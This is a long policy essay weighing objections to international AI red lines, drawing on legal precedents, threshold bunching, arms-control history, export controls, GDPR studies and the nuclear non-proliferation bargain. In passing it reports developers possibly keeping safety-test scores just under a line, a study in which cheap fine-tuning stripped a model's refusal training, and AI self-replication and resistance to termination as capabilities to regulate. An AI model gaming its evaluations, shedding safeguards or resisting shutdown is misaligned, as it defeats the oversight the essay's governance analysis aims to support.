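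In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law allowing it to do so, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice decided, by its president's casting vote, that France had to find a rule forbidding it. Under what lawyers call the Lotus principle, a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit.

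Judges still reason this way. When the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was in accordance with international law, the court looked only for a rule against it. It found none and treated that as enough to answer the question, as the law blog post *The "Old Tired" Lotus Principle in the Kosovo Case* (2010) explains. In his *Declaration of Judge Simma*, Bruno Simma called this "an old, tired view of international law". He thought the law could be deliberately silent on a question, and that conduct it does not prohibit could range from barely tolerated to desirable.

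The Lotus principle alone cannot make a red line harmful. Suppose governments ban AI from launching nuclear weapons and say nothing about AI that recommends targets. Recommending targets was already lawful unless another rule forbade it, and the ban does not change that. The legal position gets worse only if lawyers treat the omission as evidence that the negotiators accepted AI targeting advice.

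States have made that argument about nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered whether using them could ever be lawful. Treaties already restricted who could have them and where, and some governments said this showed a general prohibition taking shape. Nuclear powers replied that letting five states keep the weapons by treaty meant accepting that those states might use them. The court said that the treaties might foreshadow a general ban but did not amount to one. Both sides can therefore cite a partial ban as evidence.

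An AI treaty could run into the same trouble. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of countries without leading AI developers of their own, lists six areas on which the Global Call's workshops have converged: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and lethal autonomous weapons. On a strict reading, none of the six covers mass surveillance, the subject of the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the survey, though the campaign includes it among its examples. If a treaty covered only the six, a government that spies on its citizens could say that negotiators had discussed surveillance and left it out.

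### Crowding under the line

Economists call it bunching when people cluster on the favourable side of a cut-off. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a paper about money launderers who split up transfers to avoid bank alerts, describes the usual way to measure it. Researchers fit a smooth curve to cases well away from the cut-off, use it to estimate how many cases would lie nearby if the cut-off did not exist, and count the excess. They have used this method to study taxes, insurance, mortgages and fuel economy.

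*Discretion at the Margin* (2026) studied public purchasing in Colombia, where a purchase's estimated value determines which procedure officials must follow. Just below the lower of two legal cut-offs, there were about 49,600 more purchases than a smooth curve would predict. This excess made up 86% of all purchases in the 5% range below the cut-off. At the higher cut-off, the excess was about 3,200, or 63%. Many officials estimated a value exactly equal to the lower cut-off, which the law allows, but the share is still 82% without those purchases.

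Not every cut-off produces bunching. *Adults in the room* (2023) found none among small firms just below the revenue at which an audit became mandatory, although it cites research in which firms did adjust their reported size to avoid audits or disclosure. A Colombian official can stay below the line by recording a lower estimate, whereas a firm would have to turn away sales or falsify its accounts, and avoiding an audit may not be worth doing either.

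AI developers are probably closer to the Colombian officials. They run many of their own safety tests and decide how hard to push a model during them, so they could keep its score below a line without making it safer. But test scores are noisy, and a developer that aimed just under a line might cross it by accident, which is a reason to leave some margin.

Bunching just below a line is not enough to show that the line makes what it permits seem acceptable. The standard method assumes that the extra cases came from above the cut-off. If a developer that would have built a forbidden system builds a slightly weaker one instead, the ban has done some good. It does harm when only the measurement changes and the system stays the same, or when developers who would have stayed well below the line move closer to it because it exists.

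Japanese cars are an example of the upward pull. Japan set looser fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, in steps, and Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018) that manufacturers had added weight to about a tenth of vehicles to qualify for a looser target. Warships may be another example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, when most British cruisers were about half that size. All five signatories were soon building "treaty cruisers" at or near the limit. American designers had already been considering ships of about that size, so the treaty was not the only cause. No treaty capped the total cruiser tonnage of the three largest navies until the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

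The clearest case in AI is the US export controls on chips. In October 2022 the United States in effect barred exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and so fell just outside the rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-speed test, so the rule caught both chips, and added a lower tier of less powerful chips that exporters could ship only after notifying the government. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

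In that case a ban led to a graded duty. After companies clustered just below the limit, regulators added a notification requirement for that range. This is encouraging for red lines, but the American rule restricted hardware rather than what AI may do, and one government could rewrite it in a year. Members of a treaty could rarely change its terms that quickly.

The more precise a red line is, the easier it is to get close to it without crossing it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers were divided over red lines on AI that does AI research. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. Another, who used to work at a frontier laboratory, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Vague wording would make it harder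 to stay just short of a line, since nobody would know exactly where it was, but it would also let governments reinterpret the rule.

### Small steps past the line

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a child whose parents forbid him to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands, then wades, arguing each time that little has changed, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling called this "salami tactics", which work because each slice is too small to be worth a fight.

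The ban on conquering territory has had this kind of result. Dan Altman, a political scientist, collected attempts at conquest for *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) and found that attempts to take over whole countries became rare after the Second World War, but attempts to take parts of countries stayed much more common than scholars had thought. Aggressors increasingly seized small areas with few people and no garrison, then tried to avoid a war. Most people would prefer this to the world before 1945, even though the ban has not stopped these smaller seizures. Nuclear weapons and alliances also made large invasions more dangerous, so the ban is only part of the reason they became rare.

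AI risk can build up in small steps without an aggressor. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that slight increases in risk from one release to the next can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable. Their framework, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, covers models whose weights anyone can download. They recommend judging a new model partly by how much risk it adds to what people can already get. But each release then raises the baseline for the next. If the limit were 5% and every release added that much to the existing risk, fifteen releases would more than double it (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08) without any of them exceeding the limit. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

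### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2012, during the Syrian uprising, President Obama said that moving or using a lot of chemical weapons would cross a red line for the United States and change his calculations. By June 2013 his government had concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale several times, killing perhaps 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising the rebels more military support. On 21 August 2013 a much larger sarin attack hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The American government counted more than 1,400 dead, though other estimates are lower.

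Obama prepared air strikes and asked Congress to approve them, but Congress seemed likely to refuse. Under a Russian proposal, Syria instead joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, most of which had left the country by the middle of 2014. Meanwhile, the conventional war continued with artillery, air raids and barrel bombs. The UN's count of documented killings was about 93,000 up to April 2013 and about 191,000 up to April 2014, although part of the increase probably came from earlier deaths that the first count had missed.

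On one reading, the Syrian government could take the red line against chemical weapons to mean that it could kill people by any other means. The disarmament deal made matters worse, because Washington needed that government's cooperation for most of a year to remove the chemicals, and so had a reason not to weaken it.

On the other reading, the line did not affect the conventional killing, which foreign governments had already tolerated for seventeen months when Obama drew it. Without the line, the war would have gone on much as it did, and Syria would have kept its sarin. The timing favours this reading, but the deal may still have made Washington more passive than it would otherwise have been.

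Syria is better evidence for salami tactics. It had been allowed to keep chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, although using it as a weapon breaks the convention. Government forces began attacking with it in 2014. A typical attack killed few people and was easy to deny. In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks, about 90% of them after Ghouta. The United States launched missiles twice, after conspicuous attacks in 2017 and 2018, and let most of the smaller ones pass. Under an AI treaty, governments could likewise react to a spectacular breach and ignore a model that slightly exceeds its permitted autonomy.

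### Whether one ban uses up the political will

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout, which had contaminated milk and alarmed parents, declined. Underground tests remained legal, and the two superpowers carried out more than a thousand over the following three decades. Governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

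The historian Paul Boyer argued in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) that American concern about nuclear weapons collapsed after the test ban treaty, partly because people felt the danger had shrunk. He also gave other causes, such as the Vietnam War, which absorbed the protesters' energy. No experiment can show how much the treaty contributed.

The landmine ban of 1997 had the opposite result. Many of the same campaigners went on to win a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The difference may be that the test ban removed what most people were worried about, whereas cluster munitions still killed civilians long after wars had ended, the same harm that campaigners had objected to in mines. On this theory, an AI ban would be most likely to weaken political will if it dealt with a harm the public can see, such as AI-made child sexual abuse material. A ban on self-replication would reassure fewer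 people, because few were thinking about it.

Experiments provide a cleaner test of whether one measure lowers support for another. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that fewer people supported a carbon tax when they were also offered a nudge that enrolled households in green electricity unless they opted out. The effect disappeared once the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. The size of the effect is no guide to AI, because a red line sounds more drastic than a nudge and most participants were not legislators. But the remedy probably carries over, since campaigners can say plainly how much a ban would leave untouched.

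### A worked example

An invented example shows when a ban would do more harm than good by reducing support for other rules. Suppose the harm AI causes is proportional to a hazard score, which is 10 with no rules. A ban on the worst systems alone lowers the score to 8. Graded duties, such as testing, reporting and safeguards that increase with the risk, lower it to 4, with or without a ban.

Without a ban, the duties have a 50% chance of passing, so the expected hazard is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. If governments adopt the ban and the duties then pass with probability *r*, the expected hazard is

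4*r* + 8(1 − *r*) = 8 − 4*r*,

which is below 7 when *r* is above 0.25. The ban can therefore halve the chance of graded duties and still break even. If it cuts that chance to 10%, the expected hazard is 7.6, and governments would have done better without it.

In general, write *N* for the hazard with no rule, *B* for the ban alone, *D* for the duties and *p* for the chance that the duties pass without a ban. The ban helps when

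*r* > *p* − (1 − *p*) × (*N* − *B*) / (*B* − *D*).

| Chance of duties without a ban | Expected hazard without a ban | Chance of duties needed after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.8 | None: the ban helps even if it kills the duties |
| 50% | 7.0 | Above 25% |
| 80% | 5.2 | Above 70% |

The objection is therefore strongest where graded duties are close to passing, as in a country whose parliament is about to vote on them. It is much weaker at the UN, where binding duties on frontier developers have had little chance of being adopted. The critics' other mechanisms also matter. If developers cluster just below the line and the ban alone leaves a hazard of 9 instead of 8, the duties must still have at least a 40% chance of passing.

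Harm may also grow faster than hazard, as it would if the worst systems could cause a catastrophe. If harm is the square of hazard, the ban needs to leave the duties only a 12.5% chance, because squaring gives more weight to the extreme cases that the ban removes.

### Graded duties and yellow lines

Most red-line campaigners want other controls as well as a ban. At the London meeting that The Future Society organised, participants suggested adding third-party audits, continuous monitoring after release and compulsory disclosure of large AI workloads. Their slowdown thresholds, which they left undefined, would serve the same purpose by tightening restrictions before a system became dangerous. Several participants wanted the red lines about weapons of mass destruction to build on existing treaties, because new rules might be weaker. This would also reduce the risk of seeming to permit whatever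 a new rule left out. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any means, and a narrow new rule about AI might suggest that the convention did not cover AI.

Putting the ban and the duties in one text, as the EU did in its AI Act, removes the worry that the ban will crowd out the duties, but it may also cause both to fail. In the example above, if a ban alone is sure to pass and leaves the duties a 40% chance of passing, the expected hazard is 6.4. A combined package would need more than a 60% chance of passing to bring the expected hazard below that.

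Yellow lines add duties just below the ban. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, published a framework in which a red line marks an intolerable outcome and a yellow line is an early warning. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used the two lines to sort 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers into zones. A developer may deploy a green-zone model with routine monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

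The researchers put no model in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. None had crossed the yellow line for hacking. The red lines can be vague. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one for biology, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which closely resembles the line from Guterres that Habryka thought current models had already crossed. The yellow zone makes this less of a problem, because a model that helps a little at least triggers extra safeguards.

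A yellow line is only useful if it comes early enough. If a capability doubles every *T* months and the yellow line is at a fraction *f* of the red one, the warning lasts *T* × log₂(1/*f*) months. With a doubling time of four months and a yellow line at a quarter of the red, developers and governments would have eight months to act. The Shanghai researchers found no model past their yellow line for hacking in July 2025, and about fourteen months later OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the company's own Critical level. The two organisations measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but fourteen months is short compared with most treaty negotiations. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of the Shanghai assessment in February, and in August Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models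 crossed a key threshold.

Yellow lines can also make whatever falls below them look acceptable. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), an earlier paper on yellow lines, proposed only basic testing for models below them, which would give developers a reason to keep their scores just under yellow. Adding more lines would make each increase in obligations smaller, and so reduce the reward for staying below any one of them. Taken to its limit, this approach would replace the lines with a duty that rises smoothly with risk. Developers would then have no cut-off to stay under, but inspectors would find the duty much harder to check.

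Open weights are a harder problem. The yellow zone relies largely on checking who users are, filtering a model's outputs and monitoring how people deploy it, and a developer can do none of this after publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore treat an open model as crossing a given threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They also let the threshold depend on how well a society can absorb harm, so the same model could be acceptable in one country and not in another. This is awkward for an international line because anyone can copy the weights across a border. A line that suits a country with strong cyber-defences could allow the release of a model that endangers a country without them.

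Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing and then more broadly, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai also co-wrote the framework that cites this release as an example, so the case is not neutral. But it shows that a signatory of the Global Call can also take on graded duties, at least when it chooses them itself.

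### Writing down that silence is not permission

Diplomats have been trying since 1899 to block the legal inference that whatever a treaty does not ban is allowed. At that year's Hague peace conference, delegates could not agree whether civilians who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful fighters. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed a compromise, and the delegates adopted it. They declared that in cases their rules did not cover, civilians and soldiers still had the protection of international law, as it followed from established custom, the laws of humanity and the public conscience. Governments have since put versions of this Martens clause in other treaties, including the one that bans blinding lasers.

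Courts have taken the Martens clause seriously. An American tribunal that tried executives of the Krupp arms company in 1948 called it "much more than a pious declaration". In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the clause had proved effective in dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology. How much it achieves is less clear. Britain told the court that the clause stops anyone from treating a weapon as lawful merely because no treaty names it, but that it cannot make a weapon unlawful. *Heed the Call*, a 2018 Human Rights Watch report, argued that fully autonomous weapons would violate the clause, but governments have still not agreed to ban them.

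An AI treaty could say that nothing in it implies that an unlisted use or capability is lawful or safe. Critics could then cite the word "lawful" against governments that point to the omission of surveillance as evidence that it is lawful, and "safe" against ministers who claim that the problem is solved. Negotiators could easily add this sentence because it obliges nobody to do anything, but for the same reason it would not stop developers from building systems that fall just short of the treaty's limits. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China because the chip did not break the export rule, and sales continued until the Commerce Department changed the rule.

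## Do red lines slow useful AI or protect those already ahead?

Critics often complain both that red lines would hold back useful products and that they would protect the companies and countries already in the lead. Kratsios made both complaints in Delhi in February 2026, when he said that a focus on safety and speculative risks "inhibits a competitive ecosystem, entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries". But a rule can have one effect without the other. A rule that costs every developer the same share of its income slows them all without favouring any, and a rule that barely affects the leaders can still keep newcomers out.

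### The American objection

Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized control of AI, partly out of concern about lost growth. He also argued that excessive regulation encourages centralization and makes it more likely that people will use AI for tyranny and conquest, according to the United Nations' transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). In Delhi he compared AI to nuclear power, which he described as a foundation for abundance that people had "abandoned and left unrealized".

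The American position hardly moved over the following year. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments to see AI through a "lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. In September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026). On 19 November he told the leaders of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, in the new American sense). News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) adds that he called the technology "almost completely good" but admitted that its bad elements needed careful management.

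Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* gives the strategic reason for US opposition, that global rules might hold the United States back in its race with China. A ban that bound only Americans certainly would, but one that bound both countries, and that each could verify, would stop both from gaining from the forbidden technology. The country in front would still give up more, because it would have got there first. This may be part of why China finds global rules easier to support. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called at the November talks for AI to stay under human control.

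The American objection is narrower in practice than the speeches suggest. Kratsios said in Delhi that he favoured rules for particular uses and industries, along with a national framework that protects children. In 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. He also reached an unwritten understanding with Xi about keeping humans in military decisions, according to VOA. So the administration can accept prohibitions on some uses of AI. It objects mainly to international bodies writing or enforcing them, and to rules about dangers it considers speculative.

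The nuclear comparison doesn't help Kratsios much either. Governments agreed to stop the spread of the bomb while keeping civilian reactors legal, and Japan and South Korea built most of their reactors after promising by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The American nuclear slowdown is usually attributed to construction delays, changing safety requirements, high interest rates and weak demand for electricity. If regulation was to blame, the cause was the detailed licensing of reactors, not the ban on spreading weapons. That is a stronger argument against graded duties than against a short list of bans.

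### Whether any current model could pass

The innovation objection is strongest against the demand that developers prove in advance that their systems will not cross a line. Creative Collaboration's *‘AI red lines’ campaign launches at U.N* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, argues that a true red line would take every current model off the market. The article relies on Stuart Russell's *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, which proposes that AI systems should never try to copy themselves, break into other computers, give instructions for making bioweapons, or make false and harmful statements about real people. Russell also argued that no large language model could show that it complies with even these four lines. The last is the easiest to break. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of two of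 his children.

The article says proof is difficult because language models cannot reason, even about basic logic puzzles. This was already doubtful at the time, because two months earlier models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Even with better reasoning, proof would remain hard.

If a developer runs *n* trials of a chatbot without a breach, it knows only that the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. Suppose the developer promises that the chatbot will cross a red line at most once a year across all its users. If the chatbot has *V* conversations a year, its failure rate must be at most 1/*V*, so the developer needs 3*V* trials without a breach. That is three years' worth of ordinary conversations, however many users the chatbot has. Even then, the developer would learn little about how the chatbot responds to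 people deliberately trying to break its safeguards.

A mathematical proof would settle whether a model could cross a red line, but engineers have managed proofs of this kind only for small programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took about 20 person-years to verify. A frontier model has billions of learned numbers, and nobody has defined mathematically what counts as helping with a bioweapon.

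The 2024 IDAIS statement asked for less than this. It made developers responsible for showing "convincingly" that they would not cross a line, whether through rigorous empirical tests, quantitative guarantees, or mathematical proofs. A regulator could set a passing score for such tests, which OpenAI's framework never did for Astra's safeguards. The claim that no model could pass is therefore right about an absolute standard. With a numerical limit, models could stay on sale, though critics can still say that the tests would be expensive and the number arbitrary.

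Russell would accept the harsher result. He notes that governments do not relax their rules on medicines and nuclear power just because compliance is difficult. But his examples better support the softer standard, because regulators approve drugs with known side effects and license reactors with a small chance of meltdown.

Russell also rejects the premise that safety and growth conflict. At the launch of the Global Call, he told reporters that AI can serve economic development without general systems that nobody knows how to control, and that wanting AI for medical diagnosis does not oblige anyone to accept more dangerous systems. This is convincing for software that reads X-rays but less so for general agents, since an agent that can find a flaw in a customer's software can also find one in a power company's. Still, a company can sometimes separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones,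 as OpenAI tried to do with Astra.

### Which lines would touch products on sale

The campaign replies that its lines are narrow. Its supporters present them as prohibitions on the most severe risks, not as "a blanket moratorium on AI innovation", in the words of Fast Company South Africa, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* begins with AI's "immense potential". The ten examples vary a good deal in how narrow they are.

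| Example line | Products on sale that it might touch | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | None | None |
| Autonomous weapons | Drones that finish an attack without a pilot | Redesign or withdrawal |
| Mass surveillance | Face recognition sold to governments | Lost contracts |
| Impersonation | Automated callers that pose as people | A disclosure |
| Children's safety | Apps that "undress" photographs; companion chatbots open to minors | Withdrawal, or age checks |
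| Superhuman persuasion | Advertising and campaign tools | Depends on the test |
| Cyberattack | Hacking agents released without controls | Restricted access |
| Mass-destruction weapons | Any general chatbot | Depends on how much help counts |
| Self-replication | Coding agents | Depends on "significantly" and "capable" |
| Termination | Models that anyone can download | Possibly an end to publishing them |

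Red lines on uses of AI would mostly cost companies little, or cost them money that the campaign intends them to lose. A company whose sales agent must say it is a machine will probably survive. California has had a law since 2019 against bots that hide what they are in order to sell things or win votes, and companies still use chatbots there. Surveillance firms would lose more, as the campaign intends.

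The behaviour lines could slow useful AI much more because their wording is so open to interpretation. Segerie wrote in 2025 that current systems could not yet copy themselves at full scale on the internet. If the self-replication line covered only that ability, it would not have affected any product then on sale. But if a regulator considered a model "capable" of replication because it succeeded in Anthropic's simplified tests a year later, the line would cover GLM-5.2, which people can already download.

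Briefly's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* raises the concern that red lines would also make compliance harder for businesses that use AI. A bank that runs its customer service on another company's model would want assurance that the model won't become illegal during the contract. Clear wording would help such businesses more than lenient wording.

### Who alleges regulatory capture

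Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends its regulator to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that companies often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. One of his examples was American trucking, where the federal regulator let the number of licensed firms fall even as the industry grew quickly.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked the attack, called it "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder,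 *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, supported Anthropic, and Dario Amodei rebutted the accusation (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei's best argument was that the California law Anthropic had backed puts its main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them.

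Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in 2023, saying that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying for rules that would shut out open-source AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that he disagreed with most of this, and that it was important to start discussing how to regulate far more capable systems before they arrived. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the US Senate that year for an agency to license the most powerful models, but he also said that new rules should not stop smaller companies and open-source developers. LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, when he told a US senator alarmed by Anthropic's account of hackers using its Claude model that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him.

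People on both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Meta published its models' weights while LeCun worked there, and Sacks made his living by investing in start-ups. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal drink while the shops were shut. The bootleggers' profits did not show that the Baptists were wrong, and a company that would gain from an AI rule may likewise be right about the danger.

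None of the three leading developers signed the Global Call as a company, though they would have had reason to if red lines protected them. Altman wanted licensing in 2023, and OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would let developers cross industry thresholds once they had shown sufficient safeguards. Stigler's theory predicts that incumbents will prefer rules of this sort, because a company with a large safety staff can meet the conditions more easily than a small company can. The theory does not predict that they would particularly favour a ban that also applies to them.

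### What Europe's data protection law did to competition

The best measurements of entrenchment come from studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. It requires any organisation that handles personal data to have a legal basis, such as consent, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for violations.

For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, use of these vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, so the market became about 17% more concentrated.

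The usual measure of concentration adds up the squares of the vendors' market shares *s*ᵢ:

*H* = Σ *s*ᵢ²

Four vendors with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give *H* = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If the smallest disappears and the others keep their relative shares, *H* rises to about 0.36 (19%). Johnson and his colleagues measured a change of roughly this size. Google and Facebook gained share. The overall rise had faded by the end of 2018, but a rise persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators watched most closely.

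A second study supports the innovation objection. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that GDPR had driven out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones.

These effects are large, but the law imposes a broad duty on nearly everyone. A developer of a simple game needs legal advice if the game stores players' names, and that advice is not much cheaper for a small developer. A rule that costs every company $20 million a year takes 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million, while a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons costs neither company anything.

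A narrow ban on a capability could even help companies that are behind, because the leaders would reach the line first and have to stop there while the others caught up. This works only if no company has already crossed the line. If a government draws the line after one company has crossed it, and lets that company continue with safeguards, the ban protects that company's lead.

A ban also imposes a broad duty if every developer has to prove that it complies. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California does, but for some dangers an exemption would leave a gap. For example, Anthropic found that small models could already carry out many of the steps of self-replication, and an exemption based on revenue or computing power might cover their makers.

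### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, drew its line after five states had crossed it. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its nuclear material. In return, it has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

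Those negotiations have no deadline. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but all five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty was signed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and after India's nuclear tests in 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The states without weapons also gained something, because a country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do the same. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today.

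Some governments fear a similar division over AI. At the Security Council debate in September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister said that AI must not become a technological monopoly and that attempts to monopolise strategic advantage would fail. Algeria's foreign minister complained that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Sierra Leone wanted a global framework to limit the power that a few countries and private companies would otherwise have over everyone else. Russia doubted that the Council should handle AI, partly because Western states are overrepresented on it.

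Few of these governments objected to prohibitions as such. Pakistan wanted to ban military AI without meaningful human control, Algeria wanted a human to make every decision to use lethal force, and Sierra Leone asked for outright bans on using AI tools against civilians. But they worried about access to AI, and suspected that rules introduced for safety would end up restricting who may own the technology.

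China raised the same concern more pointedly. Its vice-minister told the Council that countries should remove artificial technological barriers and stop stretching the idea of national security, an obvious reference to American limits on chip exports. He offered developing countries 200 training programmes and wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI. These positions suit China, which is a target of the chip controls and has many allies in the General Assembly. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, denied to NBC News that the UN's new AI bodies were a top-down power grab (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*).

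The comparison with the nuclear treaty fits enforcement better than it fits the lines themselves. Each of the ten examples would forbid the same thing to every state, as the bans on chemical and biological weapons do. But if inspectors licensed large training runs, countries that already had the chips and engineers would qualify first, and a country that wanted to build its first large model would need permission from a body its rivals had designed.

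The division is also growing without any red lines. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that on 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Kratsios offers everyone else American chips and models, and says that buyers will own what American companies build for them but that no country can realistically be self-sufficient in AI. That makes the seller's goodwill important. He reminded his Indian audience that the previous American administration had put India in a second tier of buyers, under a rule that Trump repealed.

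An AI treaty could try to win consent as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Yoshua Bengio told the Council that governance should make sure everyone develops AI safely, nobody abuses it to gain an unfair advantage, and all countries share the benefits. The third aim corresponds to the nuclear treaty's promise of peaceful technology. An AI treaty would have to promise something measurable, such as computing time, because poorer governments have seen the nuclear treaty's promise of disarmament, which had no deadline, go unfulfilled.

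### Open-weight models

Both objections are strongest for open-weight models. Such a model is the cheapest way for a start-up or a poor country to get advanced AI without needing a foreign company's permission. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones, and Kratsios promoted American ones in Delhi because partner countries can adapt them to local languages. Start-ups and poor countries would therefore lose the most from a red line that stopped developers from publishing weights.

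Several red lines would be hardest to satisfy for models whose weights are published. Once the weights are public, the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is easy to undo. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used one graphics processor and less than $200 to retrain Meta's model until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests in their tests.

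Read literally, the termination line might forbid open weights altogether, since developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers. That would be unreasonable for a model that can do little more than summarise emails, and whoever runs the copy can switch off the computer. A more sensible reading would apply the line only to models that could keep themselves running against their owner's wishes. The termination line would then depend on the same measurements as the line on self-replication.

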